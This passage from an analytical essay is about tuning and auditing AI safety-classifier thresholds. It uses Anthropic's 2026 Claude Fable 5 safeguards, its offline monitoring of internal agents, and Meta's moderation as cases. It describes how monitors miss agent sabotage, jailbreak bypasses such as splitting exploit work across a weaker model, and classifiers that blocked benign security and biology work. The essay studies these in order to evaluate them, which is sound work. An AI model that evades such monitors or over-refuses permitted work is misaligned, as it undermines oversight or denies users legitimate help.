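The company can also run known harmful cases through the monitor. If the monitor misses each one with probability *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect score on 300 harmful cases therefore still allows a miss rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

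The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a company needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no alarms. Each false alarm raises the number of cases it needs.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 | about 9,500 | about 12,600 |

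These are minimums, and a good monitor can fail such a short test. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would raise no alarms on 6,000 harmless cases only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the company should plan on about 39,000 cases and allow up to 12 alarms.

The cases also have to be independent. Six thousand messages from 200 people provide much less evidence than one message each from 6,000 people, because someone whose work sets off the monitor once will probably set it off again. Similarly, 300 rewordings of the same attack are closer to one harmful case than to 300. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test, a limitation shared by the statistical guarantees discussed earlier.

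### Languages and groups of users

An acceptable average can hide a group on which the monitor performs badly. Suppose 2% of conversations are in a language where the false-alarm rate is 1%, and the rate everywhere else is 0.03%. The overall rate is about 0.05%, but those conversations produce about 40% of the false alarms.

The share of conversations that raise an alarm in each language can be calculated from the logs without labelling. A large difference between languages is worth investigating, but it does not prove a fault. Harm may be more common in one language, or more of its users may be chemists. Labels from reviewers who know the language can distinguish these explanations. Reviewers should sample a fixed number of conversations from each language, because a sample of 6,000 drawn in proportion to traffic would include only about 120 in the language that makes up 2% of traffic.

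Missed harms are harder to compare. Ruling out a 1% miss rate in each of 20 languages takes about 6,000 harmful cases in total, even if the monitor catches every one. Translating existing attacks would help, but attackers who grew up with a language use slang and allusions that a translation lacks. With 20 languages, there is also a good chance that at least one will look bad by luck, so anyone who gets a surprising result should test a second sample before changing the threshold.

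One possible fix is to give a language its own threshold, but this works only if the scores in that language are consistently too high or too low. If the monitor cannot distinguish harmful from harmless messages there, a new threshold will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, and the classifier needs better training data.

### Trying a threshold before enforcing it

A company can test a new threshold on live traffic by recording what it would have blocked while the old one stays in force. If the classifier hasn't changed, staff can apply the new threshold to saved scores and check last month's traffic in an afternoon. A new classifier has to score the traffic itself, as Anthropic's did in the month-long trial described earlier.

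Reviewers can save time by reading only the conversations that one threshold flags and the other doesn't. Moving from A to B would add about 95,000 alarms a day, around 20 of them real. A sample of 1,000 added alarms would show that nearly all are false, but would probably contain no real harm, so the silent run measures how many false alarms the change adds much better than how much more real harm it catches.

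It also cannot show how people will react to the new threshold. Users may reword a blocked request or give up, and attackers may start probing the threshold. If the new threshold is looser, nobody knows what users would have asked next in the conversations that the old one cut short. Enforcing the new threshold on a small share of traffic before extending it to everyone is therefore safer.

### Deciding in advance what forces a revision

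Staff who see a worrying number after a launch can usually think of a reason to ignore it. Ignoring it is harder if the company wrote down its conditions for revising the threshold before the launch. Some conditions are events, such as an update to the classifier or the model, a product launch in a new country, or an outside report of a serious case the monitor missed. Others are measurements, such as a false-alarm rate whose uncertainty interval lies entirely above the company's limit.

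The daily number of alarms is the easiest measurement to watch, but it barely reflects missed harms. At A, the monitor raises about 5,070 alarms a day, 70 of them real. If attackers discovered a wording that evades it completely, the count would fall to 5,000. Chance alone moves the count by up to about 140 on most days, and weekends and school holidays move it further, so the monitor could stop catching any real harm without a visible change in the chart.

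The company therefore needs a separate trigger for detection, such as a weekly run of harmful test cases. If the monitor normally catches 90% of them but catches only 75 out of 100 one week, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The company also needs to replace the cases regularly as attacks change.

Thorat and Caines recommend that organisations look for a detector's weaknesses continuously, before attackers exploit them. Pangram Labs retrains its detector on texts that the detector has trouble classifying, and Thorat and Caines credit this routine for its doing much better on their dataset than the other ready-made detectors. The threshold needs checking again after each round of retraining.

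### How Anthropic checks the monitoring of its own agents

AI companies also monitor the agents they use for their own research and programming. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning that a model reads records of the agents' actions afterward and people examine whatever it flags. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on this monitoring, with sections on how staff evaluated the automated monitors and on important limitations.

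Real sabotage by an agent is too rare to provide a test set. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which predates the August report, Anthropic and OpenAI instead write records of harmful things a misaligned agent might do and count how many of these synthetic attacks their monitors flag. Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged the attacks, but not how often the attacks passed through later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

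The missing figures can make a large difference. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that went through the August report, the monitors check all of the internal reasoning output from common agent software, 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, and as little as 0.02% of some other internal traffic. A second stage then filters the flags, and people read about 50 cases a week.

Suppose a monitor reads 25% of a company's traffic and flags 90% of the attacks it reads, the second stage passes on 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The company then catches about 13% of attacks, although the published figure for the monitor would be 90%. Lowering the monitor's threshold until it flagged 95% would raise the share of attacks caught by less than one percentage point. Reading all the traffic would raise it to about 50%, if the later stages could handle the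 extra cases.

Partial coverage is less of a problem when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. At 5% coverage and 90% detection, the monitor has about an even chance of flagging at least one of 15 separate attacks. At 0.02% coverage, the same chance would require about 3,850 attacks.

GovAI recommends that companies report their coverage, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that both shares are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Outsiders cannot yet check much of this themselves. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

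About two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most capable models.

### The traffic that no classifier read

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the contractors Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. That traffic came to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking.

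The same setting had switched off the logging, so the gap produced no alarms, no complaints about false alarms and no missing entries that a reviewer might notice. None of the methods described so far in this section would have found it. Sampling below the threshold works only on conversations that have a score, and these had none. Even if Anthropic had tuned the classifiers perfectly that year, the contractors' requests would have been handled the same way.

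The contractors were not an obviously safe group either. Vendors vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the people it worries about, so a malicious person could probably have got a job testing the models' safeguards.

After Claude Sonnet 5's search, described earlier, staff read transcripts it had flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The staff's findings are reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but The Next Web mentions no check of the others. A random sample would have settled little, because even if all 6,000 exchanges in a sample were harmless, there could still be about 66,000 harmful ones among 133 million. It would have been more useful to mix known harmful conversations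 into the search and count how many Claude Sonnet 5 found.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist.

It has found others. Also in April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers to block requests.

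A search for missed incidents can itself miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, they found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of these to Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

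Checking that a scan finds the known incidents again is sensible, but there were only four. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

A company should check that the monitor covers all of the service's traffic before checking the threshold, because coverage is easier to check. Staff can compare the number of exchanges the monitor scored with the number the service handled, taking the second number from a source that the monitor's settings can't switch off, such as billing records or computing use. They can also send a harmless test message, which should always raise an alarm, through every route into the model, including those for contractors, employees and automated tests. If the message raises no alarm on one of these routes, the company has a problem that changing the threshold can't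 fix.

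## A worked case: Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, suspended it, brought it back with stricter safeguards and then loosened those safeguards three times. It explained most of these decisions publicly, so readers can tell roughly when the threshold, the classifier or the policy changed. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic itself.

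| Date | What happened | What moved | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a very large safety margin | Policy, and possibly the threshold | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Suspension of access | None of the three | The US government, then Anthropic |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Classifier | Anthropic, working with the government |
| 7 August | Far fewer biology fallbacks | Policy and classifier | Anthropic, after consulting experts |
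| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with fewer cybersecurity blocks | Policy and classifier | Anthropic |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks of both kinds | Unclear from the published figures | Anthropic |

### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic had given its previous model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable 5 was for everyone. Anthropic wanted to release it safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

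The policy changed most in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it now sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. It said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

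For cybersecurity, Anthropic used a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A margin reduces misses because a harmful request has to look clearly safe to get through. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, since someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway.

In a July post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

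| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
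| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

The safety margin consists of the blocked requests in the last two rows. A company can create one by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier to treat such requests as harmful. Anthropic describes the size of the margin as adjustable, which fits either method. The method matters to users because a company can raise a threshold in minutes, while undoing the training takes new data and another round of tests.

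### Why "less than 5% of sessions" is not a false-alarm rate

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes fallbacks for real attacks, but these add little to it if attacks are rare.

The choice of unit matters more, because a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with thirty. If every session contained 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a fallback, the share of requests that went to the weaker model could be anywhere from 0.25% (one request in each affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions).

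An average also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back. The overall figure could still be under 5%, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. Only a separate false-alarm rate for each field would show this.

### What users complained about

Security researchers started complaining almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had switched his routine incident response and basic forensics work to the weaker model, according to an article reposted on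 longform.social.

Secure coding and incident response are both on Anthropic's July list of benign uses, so those blocks were false alarms even by Anthropic's own rules. The virologist's complaint, by contrast, is about the policy itself. We can't tell from the complaints how common such errors were, because people post about strange refusals but not about ordinary answers. The complaints are also compatible with the 5% figure, since security researchers probably account for a small share of sessions but a large share of fallbacks.

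Complaints from biologists are harder to find. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* mentions that the biology and cybersecurity classifiers had drawn complaints for flagging harmless research prompts. The backlash in its title concerned a separate set of hidden safeguards, which Anthropic made visible within days (Willison, 2026). Anthropic conceded in August that blocking almost all biology had frustrated legitimate users.

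Some experts warned instead that the safeguards might be too weak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

### The export controls and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

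Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and an OpenAI model, and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also doubted that the bypass mattered much, because people already knew that experts could jailbreak any model if they cared enough.

A large safety margin may make this kind of dispute more likely. Blocking more harmless requests gives people more harmless things to unblock and report as a bypass, and an outsider who hears that the safeguards failed can't easily judge whether anything dangerous got through. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest grade, however easy it is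 to use. If Anthropic's account of the June report is right, that bypass would probably get the same grade. But the government doesn't have to accept a scale drafted by the companies whose models it is judging, and The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes lingering uncertainty about how to assess future jailbreaks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The detection rate for other techniques could be very different. Even with this one, someone with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account. Anthropic says that when the technique does get past the classifier, what the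 model reveals isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not put a number on the increase.

The main benefit of this trade was getting the model back, which the cost formula leaves out. During the suspension nobody could use Fable 5 for anything, so even users who ran into more false alarms in July were better off than in June. By the formula alone, the trade looks bad. The flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws, so blocking the technique prevented little harm of the kind in the report, and every false alarm gave a programmer a weaker answer.

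### The August change in biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the rewritten rules and retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The new rules were meant to let through questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and more of the clinical questions that doctors and nurses ask. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules.

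The announcement does not give a missed-harm rate with the 85%. It says only that staff verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, wording that could describe a detection rate of 99% or 85%.

The drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one. If the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks a day, 20 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 15,000, the reduction is 85% whether the new classifier still catches all 20 harmful requests or only ten. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a loosening, while Anthropic says the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Both could be true, but without detection rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how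 much the classifier was loosened and how much it improved.

Anthropic later changed its description of the 85% figure. In August, it described the figure as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is closer to a change in the false-alarm rate, but it covers only the easiest questions.

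### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. In the summary of its announcement, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Further down, it tells Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities, because Anthropic had also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them.

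Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, and 40 of those interventions correctly enforced a rule that Anthropic then dropped. If the new classifier also made 20 fewer mistakes, interventions would fall by 60%, but only a third of that drop would come from better accuracy. Anthropic measured the actual drop against Fable 5's previous safeguards, so part of it may have come from removing the extra false alarms that the July classifier update caused.

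The new rule also let users look for software vulnerabilities again, the activity at the centre of the export controls. The government had intervened in June after researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. By September, any user could ask Fable 5.1 to find them in source code. Anthropic still blocked such searches in compiled programs, where the original code isn't visible, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without it.

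Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. Missing a harmful request can do more harm when the model is more capable, which justifies a lower threshold if nothing else changes. In tests on requests that an AI grader had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic took these requests from traffic to older Opus models, which was sensible because Fable users who had run into blocks might have stopped asking such questions.

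Unlike the biology announcement, the card includes evidence about missed harm. The classifiers got the top score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity requests, but a perfect score can't show how much room for error remains. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, tried harder to defeat the safeguards, using an automated attacker with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even with no failures on 100 harmful questions, the true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%.

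Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by using a weaker model for the critical steps, while Fable 5.1 contributed only pieces that looked harmless and that Anthropic's rules allow. Lowering the threshold for individual requests enough to catch such pieces would also block a lot of ordinary programming, so monitors that look at a user's activity as a whole are better suited to catching this kind of misuse.

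Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The new safeguards still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

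If the percentages are comparable, the reductions multiply, so Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 cybersecurity requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked in August, and about nine biology requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked at launch. The cybersecurity estimate is rougher because the first drop was measured per session in Claude Code and the second across several products.

### Was the large margin justified?

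Anthropic defends the launch by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Mowshowitz similarly argued that people who complained about getting Opus in 5% of sessions should have compared that with getting Opus in all of them, although he also wanted Anthropic to bring the 5% down.

A rough calculation supports them on this point. Suppose Fable 5 is one unit better than Opus 4.8 in an average session. Launching with fallbacks in 5% of sessions gave users about 0.95 units per session, while not launching would have given them none. A smaller margin, with fallbacks in 1% of sessions, would have given them 0.99, so nearly all the benefit came from releasing the model. Biologists got almost none of that benefit, but they could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

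The August classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of those days, so waiting for the classifier would have deprived users of about 40 days with the model, though Anthropic could not have known that in June.

But this argument would justify almost any margin, because users would have been better off with Fable 5 than without it even if half of all sessions had included a fallback. Critics object that Anthropic blocked legitimate work without showing a matching benefit. Comparing the launch with no launch doesn't answer that objection, since critics can accept that Anthropic was right to release the model in June and still ask why the margin had to be so large.

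The safety tests that Anthropic published at launch suggest that the whole system was hard to defeat, but they don't show how much the margin contributed. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Measuring the margin's contribution would require repeating the tests with a smaller margin.

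The closest thing to such a comparison came in September, when Fable 5.1 intervened much less often in cybersecurity than Fable 5 but resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well. This suggests that many of the earlier blocks had added little protection, which supports the critics. The evidence is not conclusive. Anthropic had also updated the classifier, which may have become better at recognising real attacks while the margin shrank, and it had described most of the tasks in an earlier version of the test as simple and unrepresentative of real use.

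There is no such comparison for biology. Anthropic justified the wide margin by the risk of catastrophe, which was as great in August as in June, so it must have concluded that the new classifier missed few of the requests that mattered. It could show this by running the June and August classifiers on the same harmful and harmless biology requests and publishing both error rates for each.

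## Pressures that push thresholds up or down

A company that sets its own threshold has a financial reason to set it too high. False alarms lose it subscribers and take up reviewers' time, while missed harms fall mostly on people outside the company, an effect economists call an externality. If externalities determine thresholds, monitors will become more permissive over time and more outsiders will be harmed.

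### The company's own cost ratio

The cost formula shows how large this effect could be. Write *R* for the cost ratio that counts everyone affected. The company pays for only part of each error, so if it considers only its own interests, it will use a different ratio:

company's ratio = R × (share of a missed harm it pays for) / (share of a false alarm it pays for)

If *R* is 10,000 and the company bears 2% of the harm from a miss but 80% of the harm from a false alarm, its own ratio is 250. In the example with 10 million conversations a day, the company would choose A, which lets through 20 more harmful conversations a day than B, although B is better once we count the effects on everyone.

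A company might also drift towards permissive thresholds without thinking about money. Complaints about false alarms arrive every day and fall soon after staff raise the threshold, but news of a missed harm may arrive a year later or never. Staff who respond sensibly to the evidence they see would therefore keep raising the threshold.

But the argument fails if the company bears a larger share of the damage from missed harms than of the damage from false alarms. The company loses almost nothing when it wrongly blocks a user who has nowhere else to go, but it can lose a great deal from one miss that makes the news.

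### Scam advertisers on Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence for the argument comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, Reuters described Meta's internal documents in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans an advertiser only when that estimate is at least 95%. Likely scammers below that level can keep advertising but have to pay more to win an ad auction.

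If the scores are calibrated, a 95% threshold implies that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. That ratio seems hard to justify if victims' losses are counted, since Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US. The higher prices Meta charges flagged advertisers complicate the calculation, because they deter some scammers and so reduce the extra harm a ban would prevent. They work rather like a fallback, except that the flagged customer is charged more. Meta says that after it introduced the higher prices, tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

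Advertising also creates an incentive that the formula leaves out. Meta loses revenue whether it bans an honest advertiser or a scammer, so even a correct alarm costs it money. According to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Because the limit covered scam ads as well as harmless ones blocked by mistake, a monitor that caught more scammers would have used up the allowance sooner. A limit on false alarms alone would have let the team ban every scammer it could identify. Meta replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

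Meta gave large advertisers more leeway. According to one document, it blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Wrongly banning a big advertiser costs more, which by itself would justify a higher threshold, but a big scammer also reaches more victims. If the cost of a wrongful ban and the harm from a missed scammer both grow in proportion to spending, their ratio stays the same and so should the threshold.

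The documents also show that in 2022, Meta directed staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. The externality argument predicts this, since those victims could cost Meta money.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is a large improvement if users were still as likely to report the scams they saw. But according to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which could discourage users from reporting again.

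### Meta's higher thresholds in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's content filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. He admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned some systems off and sometimes required several layers of review. Mistaken removals in the US fell by half within a quarter. By August, they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

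Some of this drop probably came from removing fewer posts rather than judging them better. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If a company halves its removals and halves the share of them that are mistaken, its mistakes fall by 75%.

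Meta uses prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, to measure what its systems miss. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content, which suggests many earlier removals had achieved little. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
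| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also blamed its efforts to reduce mistakes for a rise between April and June 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of the next rise to the new labelling, so the later figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones. The fall at the end of 2025 is more informative because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits it to changes in automatic detection, so the settings of those systems affected how much violent content people saw. Meta's explanation for the latest rise, given in its *Community Standards Enforcement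 Report* (2026), is harder to check from outside.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported much worse effects. It collected Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before Meta's change and the six months after. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International (2026). But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending more political content. The rate of threats per comment rose by about two-thirds and the rate of hateful remarks by about 70%, while the rate of bullying and harassment did not rise. The increase in threats is still serious, but national politics also changed over those months, and Meta disputes the findings.

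This case fits the externality argument less well than the scam ads do. Meta's new thresholds reduced complaints and shifted some harm onto the targets of abuse. But they also followed years of complaints about censorship and came shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so politics may have mattered more than revenue. If up to a fifth of removals were mistakes, some of the old thresholds may have been too low, and raising those was a problem only if Meta raised them too far.

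### A police threshold that moved the other way

British police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos. The threshold sets how close a match must be before the system suggests it. The police briefly raised their threshold, then lowered it, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian published in December 2025.

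In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced this bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

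The police's return to the lower threshold meant more false alarms, whereas Meta's thresholds for advertisers favoured misses. Each preferred the error that mostly harms someone else. When the police system misses a suspect, the police have an unsolved case, but when it suggests the wrong person, that person may have to answer questions about a crime they had nothing to do with. The externality argument therefore predicts permissive thresholds only where outsiders bear the harm from misses.

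The forces may still have been partly right, because a stricter threshold could have lost some real suspects. The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in government tests of one algorithm, at the setting British police use, more than 99% of searches returned the right person if that person's photo was in the database. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but there is no count of people questioned because of a wrong match. The Home Office says that trained officers check every result and that it has bought a new algorithm without significant bias, which would be better than either threshold.

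### Companies that chose to remove too much

Meta also lowered its threshold for hiding hostile comments after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Its systems normally had to be 80% certain that a comment was hostile, but Meta cut this to 40% for parts of the Middle East, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024). The Middle East Institute describes a further cut to 25% that applied only to Palestinian areas. In Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson explains that more comments from those areas were breaking the rules.

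A sudden rise in harmful comments can justify a lower cut-off even if the company's standards stay the same, because scores calibrated to peacetime traffic will be too low. If the overall odds of hostility rise sixfold, Elkan's correction raises a comment's score from 40% to 80%. A comment scored 25% would need a twelvefold rise to reach 80%. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in the number of comments in the region, not in the odds that each was hostile.

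So the first cut is easier to defend than the second. The correction also assumes that the classifier works equally well everywhere. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. When a classifier is unreliable, lowering the threshold mostly hides more harmless comments.

Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined two removals from this period. *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerned a video of dead and injured people near a hospital in Gaza, and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerned a post showing a woman begging her kidnappers for her life. Meta restored both after the Board picked the cases. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions but found that Meta's safeguards did too little to protect people documenting possible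 war crimes. Meta had lowered several thresholds to catch more harmful content, knowing that it would make more mistakes, and had not restored them by 11 December.

Neither removal shows the effect of the lower thresholds, though. The systems had high confidence that the hospital video broke the rules, so they might have removed it at the old threshold too. The hostage video matched a copy in a bank of banned videos, and that matching doesn't use a classifier's score.

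YouTube made a similar choice in 2020, when the pandemic sent its human reviewers home. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. YouTube could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle and leave more harmful videos up, or let its software remove videos that no person had checked. It chose to rely on the software, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

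YouTube's removals roughly doubled to 11.4 million in the second quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Half the appeals succeeded, up from a quarter. If the other removals had been wrong just as often, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than five million videos. The real number was probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it was certainly above 161,000.

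YouTube rejected the first option even though it would have produced fewer false alarms. This is partly because a video that recruits terrorists can drive away advertisers and attract regulators, while a wrongly removed video mainly hurts the person who uploaded it. YouTube also reduced the harm from wrongful removals by not counting most unreviewed removals as strikes against the uploader's account.

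### Laws that punish only missed content

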